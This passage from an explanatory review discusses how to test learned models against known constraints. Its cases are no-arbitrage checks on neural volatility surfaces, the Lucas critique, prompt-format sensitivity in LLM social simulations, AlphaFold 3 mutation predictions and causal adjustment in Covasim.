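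Rodriguez Manzi (2026), in *Volatility Surface Reconstruction Using Deep Learning Under No-Arbitrage Constraints*, trained networks to fill gaps in data on implied volatility, the volatility at which the Black–Scholes formula gives an option's market price. The data covered 3,900 sets of options on a fund that tracks the American stock market. The table compares three networks with SVI, a standard formula with five parameters per date, on 487 test sets.

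| Model | Error at missing points (percentage points of volatility) | Points that failed the butterfly test |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| U-Net | 0.46 | 42.0% |
| Transformer | 0.59 | 44.9% |
| SVI | 1.00 | 2.1% |

The networks that failed most often were about twice as accurate as the formula. Penalizing violations while adapting the Transformer to the real data cut its failure rate from 42% to 22% but raised its error by 24%. On artificial data, where the correct surfaces are smooth, the same penalty made the CNN and the U-Net slightly more accurate.

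The failure rates do not count opportunities for free profit, because the thesis tests a substitute condition. Let *k* be the logarithm of the strike relative to the share price, and let *w* be the total variance, the squared volatility times the time left. The thesis requires *w* to be convex in *k*. *Meta-Learning Neural Process for Implied Volatility Surfaces with SABR-induced Priors* (2025) uses the exact test, known as the Durrleman condition:

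(1 − *kw*′/2*w*)² − (*w*′²/4)(1/*w* + 1/4) + *w*″/2 ≥ 0.

At *k* = 0 with *w* = 0.04 and *w*′ = 0, the left side is 1 + *w*″/2, so a slightly concave curve with *w*″ = −0.1 fails the substitute test but allows no free profit. At the same *k* and *w*, a curve with *w*′ = 0.5 and *w*″ = 0 passes the substitute test but allows free profit, because the left side is −0.58. SVI curves are always convex, so SVI would do well on the substitute test even if it were inaccurate. Correct artificial surfaces failed the substitute test at 8.6% of points.

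The exact test can still expose serious faults. In the 2025 study, one network clearly violated it on 9 March 2020, during a market crash, but a version that first learned the usual shape of the curves did not. *A Geometry-Aware Residual Correction of Hagan's SABR Implied Volatility Formula* (2026) describes two learned formulas that passed the exact conditions on the grid tested. However, passing is little evidence that the price level is right. The Black–Scholes formula allows no arbitrage at any constant volatility, even the wrong one. With zero interest, a one-year call on a share at 100, with a strike of 100, costs 7.97 at 20% volatility and 15.85 at 40%. A model that used 40% when 20% was correct would pass every arbitrage check while giving about twice the right price.

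### Regularities that change when people react

Demand for a product normally falls when its price rises, if incomes and other prices stay the same. A tester can search a sales model for cases where a higher price increases predicted sales. Such cases are easy to produce. For example, hotels charge most in the weeks when most people travel, so a network trained on past bookings may learn to predict more bookings at higher prices. This violation rules out using the model to set prices, but the model's forecasts may remain good as long as the hotel keeps setting prices as usual. Demand for a few prestige goods may actually rise with price.

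In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas described a deeper problem, now known as the Lucas critique. Relationships in past data depend on what people expected at the time, and a new policy changes their expectations. Suppose that unemployment in percent follows

*u* = 5 − 0.5(*π* − *π*<sub>e</sub>),

where *π* is inflation and *π*<sub>e</sub> is the inflation that people expect. If the training data come from years when people always expected 2%, a network will learn that 6% inflation brings unemployment down to 3%. A government that acts on this can succeed briefly. Once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%. A test that requires unemployment to fall when inflation rises would pass the network and reject a model that correctly included expectations. An optimizer choosing policies would favour exactly those that depend on the old relationship.

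### Language models as simulated people

Some researchers simulate societies with language models, each prompted to act as one person. No equation describes how the group should behave, but changing a prompt's layout without changing its meaning should not affect that behavior.

Ye, Cao and colleagues tested this in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Two agents played ten rounds, with 30 runs per condition. The researchers described the same strategic character either in a paragraph or in a bullet list. With GPT-5.2, the list lowered the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points. The largest effect of changing the format was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 1 point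 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Real people also react to wording, but the layout of a character description has no counterpart in the situation being simulated. If the paragraph and the list describe the same person, there is only one human cooperation rate to match, so at least one of the two simulated rates is wrong by 38 points or more. That refutes any conclusion about cooperation that rests on one format. It doesn't show which format is closer to human behaviour, or whether either is close.

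An agent that always cooperates would pass every test of this kind. In *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents*, Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel (2026) therefore also changed something that should affect the agent's decision. Their agent manages emergency supplies at one hospital and decides whether to send a batch to another. In one version of the world, a regional arrangement covers both hospitals, and in the other, each hospital has its own arrangement. The payoffs are identical, but they expected more sharing under the regional arrangement. They combined the two versions with five kinds of background information and four prompt layouts, which gave 40 prompts for each of two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra.

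When the prompt explained how the arrangement applied to the decision, both models shared much more in the regional world. Sol's choices also became more consistent across layouts, but Terra's did not. In one local-world condition, Terra's probability of sharing was 89.9% under one wording and at most 0.9% under the other three. The longer explanations also drew more attention to the difference between the worlds, so the stronger response may not reflect a better understanding of the situation.

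Even an agent that passes both tests may be unrealistic. Greiche and colleagues give the example of a model that always shares in one world and never in the other, while people might be only slightly more willing to share in the first. The model would get the direction of the difference right but greatly overstate its size.

### Evidence beyond fixed rules

Weak checks take little computation and catch gross errors. A single Covasim run could have exposed impossible vaccination figures, and one linear program can detect a model that creates energy from nothing. But a developer can fix every detectable fault and report a perfect score without making the model more accurate, as happened with the 164 protein complexes. The checks are best used to reject models, since accepting one requires evidence of what happens when someone intervenes in the real system.

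*Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compares the structural effects of mutations predicted by AlphaFold 3 with measured ones. The predicted and measured changes at the mutated position had a correlation of about 0.75. But for mutations that deform the protein strongly, AlphaFold 3 tended to return the unmutated shape. It did worse than a baseline that assumed only the small differences normally seen between repeated measurements of the same protein.

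Economists can rarely run such experiments, but sometimes a change in law creates one. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states before and after the increase, and found that employment in New Jersey did not fall relative to Pennsylvania. Other economists disputed the result, but a tester can still check whether a model of the labour market reproduces the comparison. A single comparison like this tests the model only for similar changes in similar places.

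A tester can try to adjust for other causes instead of running an experiment. *Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* demonstrates this on Covasim, where estimates can be checked against the right answer. The researchers wanted to estimate the effect of a more infectious virus in 156 locations, but the type of virus in their data varied with location. A simple regression on infectiousness had an error of about 20%, and adjusting for people's contacts and susceptibility reduced it to 5.5%. The method works only if the tester knows which other causes to include and has measured them.

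Experts can help decide what should happen when an input changes, but they also make mistakes, as the glycine and glucose tests show. Greiche and colleagues fixed the expected direction of each response before running their agents, so they could not adjust it to fit the results. They also propose having independent raters check whether differently worded prompts mean the same thing, and having people face the same decisions as the agents so that researchers can judge the size of a response as well as its direction.
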